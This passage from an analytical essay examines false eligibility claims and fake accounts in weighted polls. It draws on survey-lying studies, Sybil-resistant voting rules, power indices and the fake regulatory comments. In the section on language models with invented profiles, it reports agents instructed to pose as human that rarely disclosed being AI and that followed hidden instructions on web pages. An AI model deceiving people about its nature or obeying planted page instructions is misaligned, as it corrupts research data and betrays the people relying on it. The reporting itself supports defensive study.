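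The researchers assigned them at random to seven groups of about 325 people. People in a control group could earn \$5 if they had ever had any vaccine, which almost everyone has. They therefore had no reason to lie when asked whether they had been vaccinated against flu in the past six months, and 52.2 percent said yes.

In three other groups, only people with a recent flu vaccination could take the survey and get paid, and in the last three, only people without one could. Within each set of three, one group was offered \$5, one \$10 and one \$20. If everybody told the truth, all seven groups should have reported about the same rate of vaccination.

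They did not. With \$5 on offer for being vaccinated, 63.1 percent said they were. If the true rate was 52.2 percent, then 47.8 percent of that group were ineligible, and the estimated share of them who lied is

$$\frac{63.1-52.2}{47.8}=22.8\text{ percent}.$$

The corresponding estimates were 22.2 percent for \$10 and 20.7 percent for \$20. Among people who had to be unvaccinated, the estimates were 10.9, 19.9 and 10.5 percent.

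These figures seem to show that people lie more readily about having had a vaccination than about not having had one, but they all depend on the control group, whose true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 58 percent. If it was higher than 52.2 percent, the first three estimates are too high and the last three too low.

The control group is unnecessary if we assume that people lie equally readily in both directions. If the true vaccination rate is $v$ and the rate of lying is $q$, the first kind of group reports $v+q(1-v)$ and the second reports $v-qv$, so the difference between them is $q$. The estimates of $q$ are 16.6 percent for \$5, 21.0 percent for \$10 and 15.4 percent for \$20, each with a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

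Larger payments did not produce more lying. In Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch cautions that the experiment tested only three amounts and that clinical trials often pay more. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, a later ethics review, still treats the effect of payment size as uncertain. Nobody seems to have run the same test with voting weights. If weights worked the same way, cutting the multiplier in the medication poll from five to three would reduce the harm from each lie but not the number of lies.

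People fake serious illnesses as well as lying about trivial things like flu vaccinations. *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer* describes a study that recruited through Facebook and attracted 29 impostors. Staff recognised them by signs such as dead phone numbers and refusal to turn on a camera. In a migraine study, *Too little, too late*, the researchers judged two of the three people in one focus group to be impostors because their introductions did not match the forms they had filled in.

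Such cases show that some people will falsely claim to have even a painful illness, but not how often people lie. The researchers counted only the impostors they caught and did not know how many healthy people had seen the advertisement.

### Caste and land in colonial Punjab

False claims can also spread slowly through a whole population when the reward is a public benefit. In 1901 the British government of Punjab created a legal category of agricultural castes. Members could sell or mortgage land only to other members. Because they already owned most of the land, this rule almost shut everyone else out of the market. From 1902 the government also used the category to decide who could receive newly irrigated land.

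In *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, Cassan (2013) used census records from 1881 to 1921 to estimate how many people changed their declared caste in response to the law. He compared the growth of agricultural and other castes before and after the law, and used neighbouring princely states, where it did not apply, as a further check. After ruling out migration and differences in birth and death rates, he estimated that 7.5 percent of those with an incentive to change caste did so within 20 years. They received between 3.9 and 8.2 percent of the land that the government distributed.

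This rate is lower than most of the survey estimates, although land was worth far more than a few dollars. Caste was harder to fake than kayak ownership because neighbours and officials knew people's families, and the administration issued instructions for stopping false claims. The rate describes lying under some scrutiny, so a developer cannot use it to predict how many people would lie if nobody verified their claims.

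In Punjab, whole castes sometimes applied to officials to have their designation changed. Other people got around the law without a false claim, by having a real member of an agricultural caste take the land for them. In the medication poll, the equivalent would be a patient who votes as someone else asks.

### Language models with invented profiles

An AI agent (a language model with software that lets it read web pages, click and type) can now fill in the form for a participant, under an invented profile. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested nine such agents in January and February 2026 for *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026). They gave each agent an age and a sex, instructed it to identify as human, and ran it 40 times through a survey about AI that 3,242 Americans had already taken.

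The survey asked people to rate their own expertise in AI from 0 to 10 and explain the rating, so the agents had to invent a claim of expertise and defend it. Their ratings looked fairly human, but their explanations and other free-text answers differed much more from those of real people, especially when small, freely available models wrote them. Rilla and colleagues compared averages over many runs, which does not establish how reliably anyone could recognise a single fake.

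No single technical check caught all nine agents. Two failed Google's bot-detection test on every run, and two others were detectable because they tried to paste text. The free models never pasted and rarely failed Google's test, but they always followed one kind of hidden instruction on the page.

One agent cost about 4 cents per survey, and the most expensive cost \$1.81. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity. At 4 cents each, 490 invented patients would cost less than \$20 in usage fees, but whoever sent them would still need accounts.

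Agents nevertheless seem to have been rare. Rilla and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that found few agents on most survey platforms. They argue that these estimates are a poor guide to the future, because agents that are free to use remove much of the cost that held people back. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found no agents among 250 participants in July and August 2025.

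They did suspect some participants of using language models to write their answers, fewer than 10 percent on the survey platform Prolific and more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They inferred this mainly from copying and pasting and had no way to confirm it. The figures also don't measure how many people lied about who they were, since a real patient can paste in an answer from a chatbot.

When Xu and Malkin tried out commercial agents themselves, the agents often said they were AI and declined surveys meant for people. Rilla and colleagues told agents to pose as human, and most of these rarely or never disclosed that they were AI. Only one did so regularly, in 40 percent of its runs. A developer could ask respondents whether they are AI, but the question would mainly catch agents whose users had not told them to lie.

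### AI trainers and citizens' assemblies

Annotators, also called AI trainers, may get paid work that is closed to others by claiming a medical degree or a particular country of residence. Workers on Mechanical Turk have a similar incentive, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often annotators falsely claim either.

Other research has found scattered cases of people apparently lying about their location. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports seven suspected impostors in its first two online focus groups for people in the United Kingdom. Some did not seem to know British supermarkets, and some sent emails with timestamps from other time zones. Similar checks might expose AI trainers who give a false location, but they would not reveal how many people had lied.

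Organisers of citizens' assemblies also do not seem to have published counts of which features volunteers misreport. The research on selection rules does not depend on such counts. Baharav and Flanigan assume that volunteers can freely misreport any feature and know exactly how the algorithm works and who else is in the pool. They acknowledge that this may look extremely pessimistic, but they want guarantees that hold however people behave. Their results therefore show how much damage a given number of liars could do, but not how many there will be.

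The Mechanical Turk results suggest that volunteers would misreport education or opinions more often than age or gender, which other people can see when the panel meets. Organisers could test this by checking the answers of a small random sample of volunteers against records.

### Lying for money and lying for influence

Almost all of these rates come from people who lied to get paid, and the Punjab estimate comes from people who wanted land. In the medication poll, someone who makes a false claim gains only a larger say in what a chatbot does. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people lie for that reason.

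The evidence does apply if the developer pays participants and admits only patients, because healthy people would then have the same reason to lie as the workers who claimed to own kayaks. This version of the poll is realistic, since AI developers often pay for human feedback.

When extra weight is the only reward, the rate of false claims could be lower. One false claim changes almost nothing, so many people would not bother to lie. But someone with strong views may feel justified in lying, and a campaign can ask thousands of supporters to do it. *A call for action on imposter participants* lists sociopolitical motives alongside money and attention-seeking, and warns that impostors also join schemes in which patients advise researchers. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* also mentions people who want to influence a study's results. Neither paper estimates how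 common such people are.

The motive also affects how an impostor votes. Someone who lies for \$5 has no particular reason to favour detailed medication advice, and impostors with ordinary opinions barely change the result. But an impostor who lies to gain influence wants a particular answer, and 341 false ticks by yes voters were enough to change the outcome. A small campaign can therefore do more harm than a much larger number of people who only want the money.

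Paid impostors' answers do not help much in predicting votes. In the Mechanical Turk studies, men posing as women exaggerated women's liking for pink phone cases, as if acting out a stereotype. Workers who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing agreed less with a statement by the Pope than real Catholics did, and may have been giving their own opinion. In the flu experiment, the groups with a reason to lie expressed much the same attitudes to vaccines as comparable people in the control group.

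A developer can still use the measured rates to test a design. At the flu experiment's lowest estimate, 10.5 percent, the poll would have 1,029 impostors, who would make up 84 percent of the claimants. At its highest, 22.8 percent, it would have 2,234, who would make up 92 percent. The patients' share of the total weight would fall from 9.3 percent to 6.7 percent in the first case and 5.1 percent in the second. These figures give good reason to distrust a plan that works only if fewer than 2 percent of healthy people lie, though they are not forecasts.

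### Measuring the rate in the poll itself

The developer can get a better estimate by copying the flu experiment. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen participants see the question about the illness before they learn that it affects anyone's weight, and the other 9,000 see the usual form. If 5 percent of healthy people lie for the extra weight, about 20 of the 1,000 will tick the box, compared with 69 in every 1,000 of the others. The difference implies that 5 percent of healthy people lie, with a margin of error of about one point. Mistaken ticks should be equally common in both groups, so they don't affect the difference.

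Asking people about themselves before any reward depends on their answers can also prevent false claims. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend doing this and later inviting only those who qualify. It works best the first time. If the developer ran a poll every month, participants would learn that their answers determine their weight in the next poll, much as Chandler and Paolacci's participants learned from earlier studies what to say.

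Another method is to count how many people make a claim that cannot be true. In *Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism” Improves Health Survey Data*, Hays, Qureshi and colleagues added two invented illnesses to a list of real ones. Of 6,832 Mechanical Turk workers, 15 percent claimed to have at least one of the invented illnesses. Three months later, the researchers asked 1,031 workers who had claimed neither the first time, and 6 percent now claimed an invented illness.

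From this, Hays and colleagues estimate that 25 percent of the sample were fakers. A simple model gives the same number if both percentages are treated as shares of the whole sample. Suppose a fraction $f$ of people are fakers, and each falls for the trap with probability $d$ every time. Then $fd=0.15$ and $f(1-d)d=0.06$, so $d=0.6$ and $f=0.25$. But the 6 percent is a share of only the people who passed the first time. Correcting for this and using the exact counts lowers the estimate to about 22 percent.

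Many of these people may have been clicking carelessly rather than lying, since those who claimed an invented illness reported 15 health conditions on average, against 4 for everyone else. The trap also misses careful liars. If the form says which illness earns extra weight, a liar will tick that one and not the invented one. The trap would catch more of them if the form listed several illnesses without saying which one counts.

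A developer can also repeat the status question later and look for contradictions. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India* describes a survey that asked about age and gender at the end, when people were more likely to have forgotten what the study required. It cites earlier work in which more than 20 percent of Mechanical Turk respondents misreported their age to qualify, and 6 percent misreported their gender. People who remember their first lie can repeat it, so the number of contradictions is only a minimum estimate of the number of false claims.

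Finally, the developer can ask some claimants for proof. Netzer, one of the three researchers behind the kayak study, wanted people who had written more than ten reviews on the website Yelp, and almost 900 workers started his study. When he then asked for a screenshot of their reviews, all but 33 dropped out. Some of those who left may have been real reviewers who found the screenshot too much trouble or did not want to connect their reviews to their worker account, so the 96 percent who dropped out cannot all be counted as false claimants.

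The medication poll would have the same problem. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 690 claimants at random and asks each for a doctor's letter. About 29 of them will be patients, but if a fifth of patients refuse, only about 23 letters will arrive. The developer then knows that at least 23 of the 100 are genuine, but cannot tell how many of the other 77 are impostors.

To find out how often real patients refuse, the developer could make the same request of patients recruited through a clinic. If 80 percent of them send a letter, dividing 23 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 29 genuine patients per 100 claimants. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about ten points, which is small enough to show that most claimants are impostors. The developer should ask for the letters only after people have made their claims, because announcing the check in advance would change the rate of false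 claims.

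## Working out what one person gains from several accounts

All the rates of lying above are for people who each answer once. If the developer of the medication poll doesn't check who is behind each account, one person can answer as often as they like.

Computer scientists first studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. The usual protection against a faulty or hostile computer is to give the same job to several computers. This protection fails if one machine is posing as all of them. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the trick and argued that in a large network of strangers, nobody can reliably tell whether two accounts have different owners unless a trusted authority confirms that they do.

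### False ticks on fake accounts

Suppose a healthy participant opens 39 extra accounts and ticks the illness box on all 40. Each account then counts five times, so together they have a weight of 200, as much as 40 patients or 200 ordinary participants. The 40 accounts would have a weight of 40 without the ticks, and a single account with the tick would have a weight of five.

A weight of 200 is about 1.8 percent of the total if nobody else lies, which is not enough to change the result. With the opinions assumed earlier, the no side leads by 6,080 units to 4,720. A yes voter who ticks the box on their own account and on 272 extra ones adds 1,364 units and wins. Changing the result took 341 impostors with one account each, because a false tick adds only four units to an existing vote, while a new account with the box ticked adds five.

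The bigger difference is the number of people needed. A campaign has to find 341 supporters willing to lie, but one person can hold 273 accounts and have a cheap AI agent fill in the forms.

Fake accounts also get around a protection that worked against impostors. When the developer reserved 20 percent of the weight for people who ticked the box, 490 impostors who all favoured yes moved the result only from 48.0 to 48.3 percent. Each of them had left the group that shares the other 80 percent, and so had taken a yes vote away from it. A fake account is new and takes nothing away. With 201 extra accounts that all tick the box and vote yes, the yes side gets

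$$0.8\times 0.40+0.2\times\frac{160+201}{200+201},$$

which is just over 50 percent. The fixed share still limits the fake accounts to 20 percent of the weight, but here that is enough.

The developer might notice that 473 accounts claim an illness that should affect about 200 participants. From that figure alone, the developer could not tell whether 273 people had lied or one person controlled all the extra accounts.

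### Splitting and merging a stake

People can copy a tick onto any number of accounts, but some kinds of stake can only be divided among them. Suppose the developer instead weights participants by the hours they spent using the chatbot last month, and nobody can fake those hours. Someone who spreads 100 hours over several accounts still has 100 hours in total. Whether they gain votes by splitting their hours depends on the formula that turns hours into votes.

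If $s$ hours earn $s^a$ votes, a person who divides them equally among $k$ accounts gets

$$k\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^a = k^{1-a}s^a.$$

A person therefore gains votes by splitting when $a$ is less than 1 and loses votes when $a$ is more than 1. The table shows the total votes of a person with 100 hours.

| Formula | One account | Two accounts of 50 hours | 100 accounts of one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
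| One vote per account | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Square root of hours | 10 | 14.1 | 100 |
| Proportional to hours (linear) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square of hours | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

Designers choose square roots to give bigger stakes more say without letting them dominate. The idea dates back at least to 1946, when Penrose proposed giving countries seats at the United Nations in proportion to the square root of their population (mentioned in Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021, *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*). A country of 100 million people would then double its seats by breaking up into four equal parts. Countries rarely break up, but a chatbot user can open four accounts in a few minutes. A heavy user with a stake of 100 gets 10 votes with one account but 100 votes by splitting the stake equally across 100 accounts, the same as under linear weighting, so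 the square root restrains only honest users.

When weights rise faster than the stake, people can gain votes by combining accounts instead of splitting them. Under the square formula, two people with 50 hours each have 5,000 votes between them, but 10,000 if they share a login.

Only a linear formula, with votes proportional to hours, keeps a person's total the same however they split or merge accounts. Even small departures from it can let people gain from extra accounts. If everyone gets one basic vote plus one per hour, a person with 100 hours has 101 votes from one account and 200 from a hundred. If the developer limits each account to 50 votes, a person can get around the limit with a second account. If anyone with at least 50 hours gets five votes, a person with 100 hours can split them between two accounts and get ten.

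### Splitting votes for bargaining power

Even with linear weights, a voter can sometimes gain by splitting, because having more votes is not the same as having more power to swing a decision. Game theorists study this in weighted voting games, where each player has a number of votes and a group wins if its votes reach a quota.

The Shapley–Shubik index is one measure of a player's power. It is based on all the possible orders in which the players could join a group one at a time. In each order, the player whose votes bring the group up to the quota is pivotal. A player's index is the share of orders in which that player is pivotal, so the indices of all the players add up to 1. The Banzhaf index is a similar measure based on groups instead of orders. It is the number of groups that a player can turn from losing to winning by joining, divided by the total of these numbers for all players.

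*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three players who have two votes each. The players could be three patient organisations that have to agree on the medication question. Because their votes are equal, each has a third of the power. One then splits into two organisations with one vote each.

With a quota of five votes, a small organisation is pivotal only if it joins third, after both large ones, because they bring four votes and it adds the fifth. This happens in two of the 24 orders in which the four organisations can join, so each small organisation has an index of 1/12. Together they have 1/6, half of what the undivided organisation had.

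With a quota of six votes, all the organisations must agree, so the last to join is always pivotal and all of them have equal power. The split turns one of three players into two of four, which raises their combined share of power from a third to a half.

| Votes needed | Power before the split | Shapley–Shubik power after | Banzhaf power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
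| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Aziz and colleagues prove that a player who splits in two can at most double their power on either index. In a game with $n$ players, splitting can also reduce Shapley–Shubik power by a factor of up to $(n+1)/2$, so a careless split is risky. They also prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives a poll little protection, because the problem becomes tractable when the numbers of votes are not huge.

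An attacker may not need to find the best split. Gafni and colleagues studied splits into any number of parts. If only one player has more than one vote, splitting into single votes gives that player Shapley–Shubik power equal to their share of the votes, and no other split gives more than twice that power.

Splitting into several accounts can greatly increase a player's power. Suppose one player has 40 votes, 60 others have one each, and a decision needs all 100. Every vote is needed, so all 61 players have equal power, and the player with 40 votes has 1/61 of the total, or 1.6 percent. If that player splits into 40 accounts with one vote each, there are 100 equal players, and the 40 accounts together hold 40 percent of the power.

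The main theorem of Gafni and colleagues limits what people can gain from several accounts. Players with more than one vote, however many there are, have a combined Shapley–Shubik power of at most twice their combined share of the votes. The Banzhaf index has no such limit, so a designer who wants this guarantee has to measure power by the Shapley–Shubik index.

These indices describe bargaining power more than influence over a count. Gafni and colleagues point out that if all the parts of a split player keep voting the same way, the split may not change any decision. It changes how much the parts can demand in return for their support. In the medication poll, nobody bargains and the developer adds up the weights, so a person gains no weight by splitting a linear stake. The theory would matter if the developer divided a payment among participants according to their power, or if the weighted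 votes belonged to council members who negotiate.

### Protecting the status quo

The developer may have to accept that some accounts are fake and choose a rule that still works. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, by Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, does this by making it harder to change the status quo than to keep it. It builds on *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), in which the status quo is always one of the options. Theorists have found almost no useful voting rules that lack such a default and still give people no reason to create extra accounts.

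Shahaf and colleagues want a voting rule to have two properties. Safety means that fake voters cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine ones. Liveness means that genuine voters can change it even if all the fake voters object. Safety is worth little without liveness, because a rule that never changes the status quo is also safe.

Let $\sigma$ be the fraction of voters who are fake. In the worst case, all of them vote for a change that only half of the genuine voters support. The change then gets

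$$\sigma+\frac{1-\sigma}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sigma}{2}$$

of the votes. If the rule requires more than this, no change can pass without a majority of the genuine voters. Any lower requirement would be unsafe.

For liveness, the worst case is that all the fake voters oppose the change. The genuine voters make up $1-\sigma$ of the total and have to reach the threshold on their own, so the fraction of them in favour must exceed

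$$\frac{1+\sigma}{2(1-\sigma)}.$$

This fraction reaches 1 when $\sigma$ is one third. From that point on, the fake voters can block every change, even one that all the genuine voters want.

| Fake voters (percent) | Votes a change needs (percent) | Genuine support it needs if all fake voters object (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
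| 30 | 65.0 | 92.9 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

Shahaf and colleagues consider the requirement quite reasonable as long as fewer than 10 percent of the voters are fake. They extend the method to choosing among several options and to choosing a number, such as an interest rate. When voters choose a number, the rule ignores enough of the most extreme votes.

These results assume that every account has one vote. When weights differ, the same algebra works if $\sigma$ is the fake accounts' share of the weight. A developer who instead uses the fake accounts' share of all accounts will set the threshold too low. Suppose the chatbot currently gives no detailed medication advice, and someone adds 400 fake accounts that tick the illness box and vote yes. They make up 3.8 percent of the accounts, so the developer sets the threshold at 51.9 percent, and the yes side wins with 52.5 percent. But the fake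 accounts hold 15.6 percent of the weight, so the threshold should be 57.8 percent, and the yes side would then lose.

Extra weight also reduces the number of fake accounts needed to reach the one-third limit, from 5,000 with equal weights to 1,080 with fivefold weights. A rule meant to help patients therefore makes it much easier for one person to block any change that patients want.

A supermajority can also stop ordinary impostors if the developer treats each impostor's four extra units as fake weight. The 490 impostors considered earlier have 1,960 extra units, or 15.4 percent of the total, so the threshold should be 57.7 percent. The yes side got 52.4 percent when all 490 voted yes, so it would now lose.

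To set the threshold, the developer needs an estimate of $\sigma$. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their social media profiles, and adding a safety margin. Such checks get harder as AI agents become better at inventing people.

The method also assumes that all the genuine voters vote. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three genuine voters oppose a change and two fake voters support it. If only one of the genuine voters takes part, the change passes by two votes to one. The paper also cites a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5 percent of about 64,000 eligible residents took part. If 4,800 fake accounts had also voted, they would have made up 7 percent of the roll but half of the voters.

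Their remedy is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. In the small example, two of these would keep the status quo by three votes to two. In a yes-or-no vote, this amounts to requiring a supermajority, but the number of added votes can allow for both fake voters and genuine ones who abstain. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule offers a better trade-off between safety and liveness if any genuine voter might abstain.

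All these rules favour the status quo. If the chatbot already gave detailed advice and most patients thought it dangerous, the supermajority rule would keep that advice in place. People who like the status quo also gain from fake accounts, even when these are well below the one-third limit. If the 400 accounts voted no, and the developer set the threshold correctly, detailed advice would need support from 68.5 percent of the genuine weight.

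### Fake comments to American regulators

The one-third limit would be reassuring if attackers rarely came near it. The best-documented mass case went far beyond it.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. More than 22 million comments arrived. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The fake comments came from both sides, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Marketing firms working for the big internet providers generated 8.5 million of them, for which the providers paid more than \$4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the providers knew about the fraud.

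The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that about 7.7 million of the others apparently came from one college student in California. That is about 35 percent of all the comments. If they had been votes under a supermajority rule, the student alone could have blocked any change.

These were public comments, not votes. Marcum and Paine (2026), both former federal officials who used to handle public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Legally, the arguments in the comments matter more. Large numbers still attract press coverage and can make a proposal look popular or unpopular.

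In 2026, one person could inflate those numbers without opening any extra accounts. The government website regulations.gov asked commenters who attached a file how many people or entities their comment represented. They could enter anything from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that figure to the public count, which is like letting participants in the medication poll choose their own weight. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

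The same count showed 496,606 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules, of which the site had published 164,654. News reports used the larger number; Walsh (2026), for instance, wrote of about 500,000 comments in *K-12 Community Urges Trump Administration to Rethink Grant Rule Changes*. The count also showed 656,575 comments received and four published on a technical order about one model of aircraft, though such orders usually attract only a handful of comments.

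Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone else exploited the form. Agencies sometimes publish one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which also leaves a gap between the two counts. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026, but it did not correct the old totals.

Other recent campaigns used stolen names. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of more than 12,000 comments sent to the US Department of Labor in 2026 in support of a plan to open retirement savings to private equity and cryptocurrency. Each comment followed one of five templates. They arrived in nearly equal daily batches for a week and then stopped. At least two carried the names of people who had died.

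In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing two clean air rules it had proposed. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who replied said they had not sent anything, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The agency's board rejected the rules. The article suggests that the comments swayed the board, but the natural gas industry was also lobbying against the rules, so the effect of the comments is hard to separate from that of the lobbying.

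Contacting a sample of senders is much like the check that Shahaf and colleagues recommend for estimating $\sigma$. It exposed fakes that checking names against public records might have missed, since many of the names belonged to real people. But the result covers only those who replied, and people may be more likely to reply if someone has misused their name.

### Making accounts costly

The providers in the net neutrality case paid about 50 cents per fake comment. At that price, the 273 accounts that change the medication poll would cost less than \$140. An obvious response is to make each account require more money, time or effort.

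Douceur pointed out that any requirement for an account has to be light enough for the participant with the fewest resources to meet. An attacker with $\rho$ times those resources can therefore meet it $\rho$ times and have $\rho$ accounts. Such requirements limit the number of fake accounts but cannot eliminate them unless everyone has equal money, free time and skill. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, finds that resource tests are nevertheless the most commonly proposed defence.

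It also matters whether people can reuse a resource. Douceur proves that if the tests happen at different times, one attacker can pass any number of them, because the resources become free again after each test. A puzzle that keeps a computer busy for ten minutes therefore does little to stop an attacker in a poll that stays open for a month. The developer could make everyone solve it in the same ten minutes, but would then lose participants who are at work, asleep or in hospital. By contrast, an attacker who has spent \$5 on one account cannot spend it again on the next.

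Suppose the developer charges \$5 per account, so the 273 accounts cost \$1,365. Because the attacker ticks the box on every account, they pay \$1 per unit of weight, while an honest healthy participant pays \$5. Giving extra weight to unchecked claims therefore makes each unit of weight cheaper for people who lie.

A higher fee would make each account more expensive for an attacker, but it would also drive away honest participants, who have little reason to pay for a tiny share of the result. If a \$50 fee kept away nine out of ten of them on each side, the no side's lead would shrink from 1,360 units to 136. An attacker would then need only 28 accounts, which would cost \$1,400 in total, hardly more than before.

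Some groups of honest participants would probably leave at higher rates than others. A fee is hardest on people with little money, and a long questionnaire is hardest on people with little time or energy. Patients may well be short of all three, and they are the people whose voice the weighting was meant to strengthen.

The developer could avoid charging anyone by letting existing participants vouch for new ones, as members of a patients' group might. Douceur shows that this fails once attackers have enough accounts. If three accounts are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as they like. The remaining option is the outside authority that Douceur thought necessary, such as an issuer of personhood credentials. Each credential shows that its holder is a real person with only one credential from that issuer.

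## Deciding whether to weight people unequally at all

The developer of the medication poll could drop the illness box and count every account once, so that nobody could gain by claiming to be ill. But the patients would lose their extra say, and the developer might lose the benefit of their knowledge. Whether that is a good trade depends on what equal votes protect and how much a poll gains from unequal ones.

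### What equal votes protect

A rule that counts all votes equally is anonymous, meaning it ignores who cast which ballot. According to Conitzer and colleagues, anonymity expresses the idea that a voting rule should not favour some voters over others.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano judges whether a voting procedure is egalitarian by looking at properties such as anonymity, which means that the result does not depend on who cast which vote. He argues that outcomes alone do not show whether a procedure is egalitarian. The outcomes of a majority vote can look unequal, since some people get what they want and the rest are disappointed. Majority rule is anonymous, but plural voting, in which some people have several votes, is not.

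### Why resisting false names requires equal votes

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove that any rule with two modest protections must be anonymous. The first, false-name-proofness, here means only that nobody gains by casting the same ballot again under another name, for example by refreshing a web page and clicking the same option. The second, participation, means that nobody does better by staying away than by voting. The proof assumes that voters are never indifferent between two options and that a new account can take any name not already in use.

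Suppose Ann has voted, and an identical ballot then arrives under the unused name Bob. If Ann opened Bob's account herself, false-name-proofness means that the extra ballot doesn't get her a better result. If Bob is a real person with the same preferences as Ann, participation means that his ballot doesn't get him a worse one. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the result must be the same too. Let $f(V)$ be the result when a group $V$ that includes Ann votes, and let $\succeq$ mean "at least as good, by Ann's preferences". Then

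$$f(V)\;\succeq\; f(V+\text{Bob})\;\succeq\; f(V).$$

Since Ann is never indifferent between different results, the two results must be identical. A duplicate ballot therefore changes nothing.

Bob can therefore replace Ann. Adding Bob's identical ballot to a poll in which Ann has voted doesn't change the result, and neither does then removing Ann's ballot, which is now a duplicate.

Swapping the ballots of two people who have both voted takes more steps, because both names are already in use. One can first move every ballot, one at a time, to an unused name, and then move them back to the original names in any order. No single move changes the result, so the whole reshuffle doesn't either, and the rule is anonymous.

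Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that neither protection is enough on its own. A rule that adopts one named person's first choice whenever that person votes, and otherwise keeps the status quo, satisfies participation but is not anonymous. It also rewards false names when the real person is absent. In their example, a planner wants to follow the views of a public figure on the social network X. If the public figure has no account, an impostor can create one in that name and gain the public figure's influence.

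If the rule instead adopted the named person's last choice, nobody else would have any reason to vote under that name. The rule would then be false-name-proof but still not anonymous. It would also fail participation, because the named person would do better by not voting.

The first rule resembles the medication poll, where anyone can claim the label that carries extra weight. If the developer could verify illnesses, the theorem would no longer apply. A healthy person might still open many ordinary accounts, but couldn't open a patient's account. The developer could then use the rule "give detailed advice if at least one patient wants it". Duplicate ballots wouldn't change the result and nobody would have a reason to abstain, but the rule would ignore healthy participants. The theorem therefore counts against giving extra weight to unverified status, but doesn't settle whether people with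 verified status should get more.

### How little such rules can respond to votes

If duplicate ballots change nothing, the result can depend only on which ballots appear, not on how many people cast each one. A yes-or-no poll then has only three situations: everyone votes yes, everyone votes no, or the votes are mixed. The participation requirement leaves four possible rules. Two always give the same answer, however people vote. Under the third, the result is yes if at least one person votes yes, and under the fourth, only if everyone does.

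In the medication poll, 4,080 of the 10,000 participants want detailed advice and 5,920 do not. The third rule would provide the advice even if 9,999 people opposed it, and the fourth would refuse it even if 9,999 people wanted it. None of the four rules treats yes and no alike. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can combine their two protections with equal treatment of the options, however many options there are.

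That result is about rules that leave nothing to chance. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) also considers rules that use chance, and requires that nobody gain from casting extra ballots, identical or not. The paper proves that every rule that meets this requirement, satisfies participation and treats the options alike will, with some fixed probability, ignore the ballots and pick an option at random. Otherwise, the rule draws two options at random. If all the voters prefer the same one of the two, that option wins, and if they disagree, a fair coin toss decides between them.

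With two options, the most responsive rule of this kind follows a unanimous vote and flips a coin in every other case. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out that an option that 100 people prefer and one person opposes then wins only half the time. With more options, even a unanimous favorite can lose. If every voter ranks the same one of ten options first, a random pair includes that option only 20 percent of the time, so it wins at most 20 percent of the time.

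Bu (2013), in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness*, helps explain why these rules are so unresponsive. Bu proved that a rule resists extra ballots of any kind if it is anonymous, strategyproof and population monotonic. Population monotonic means that adding voters never makes an existing voter better off. If nobody is indifferent between options, every rule that resists extra ballots also has all three properties.

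Population monotonicity is the most restrictive of the three. A ballot doesn't show whether it comes from a new person or from an earlier voter's second account. So a rule that gives Ann no benefit from a second account must also give her none when another person votes the same way she does, even though the point of counting votes is that support from more people should help.

Polls on several features at once leave slightly more room for rules that resist fake accounts. For people who judge each feature separately, Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a rule in which each voter lists the features they want, and identical lists count only once. The rule adopts every feature that appears on more than half of the different lists. Someone with fake accounts gains nothing by repeating a list, but might gain by submitting several different ones. In a large poll, however, the result would hardly depend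 on opinion. Three features make eight possible lists, counting the empty one, and among 10,000 people somebody would probably submit each of them. Every feature is on exactly four of the eight lists, which is not more than half, so the rule would adopt nothing.

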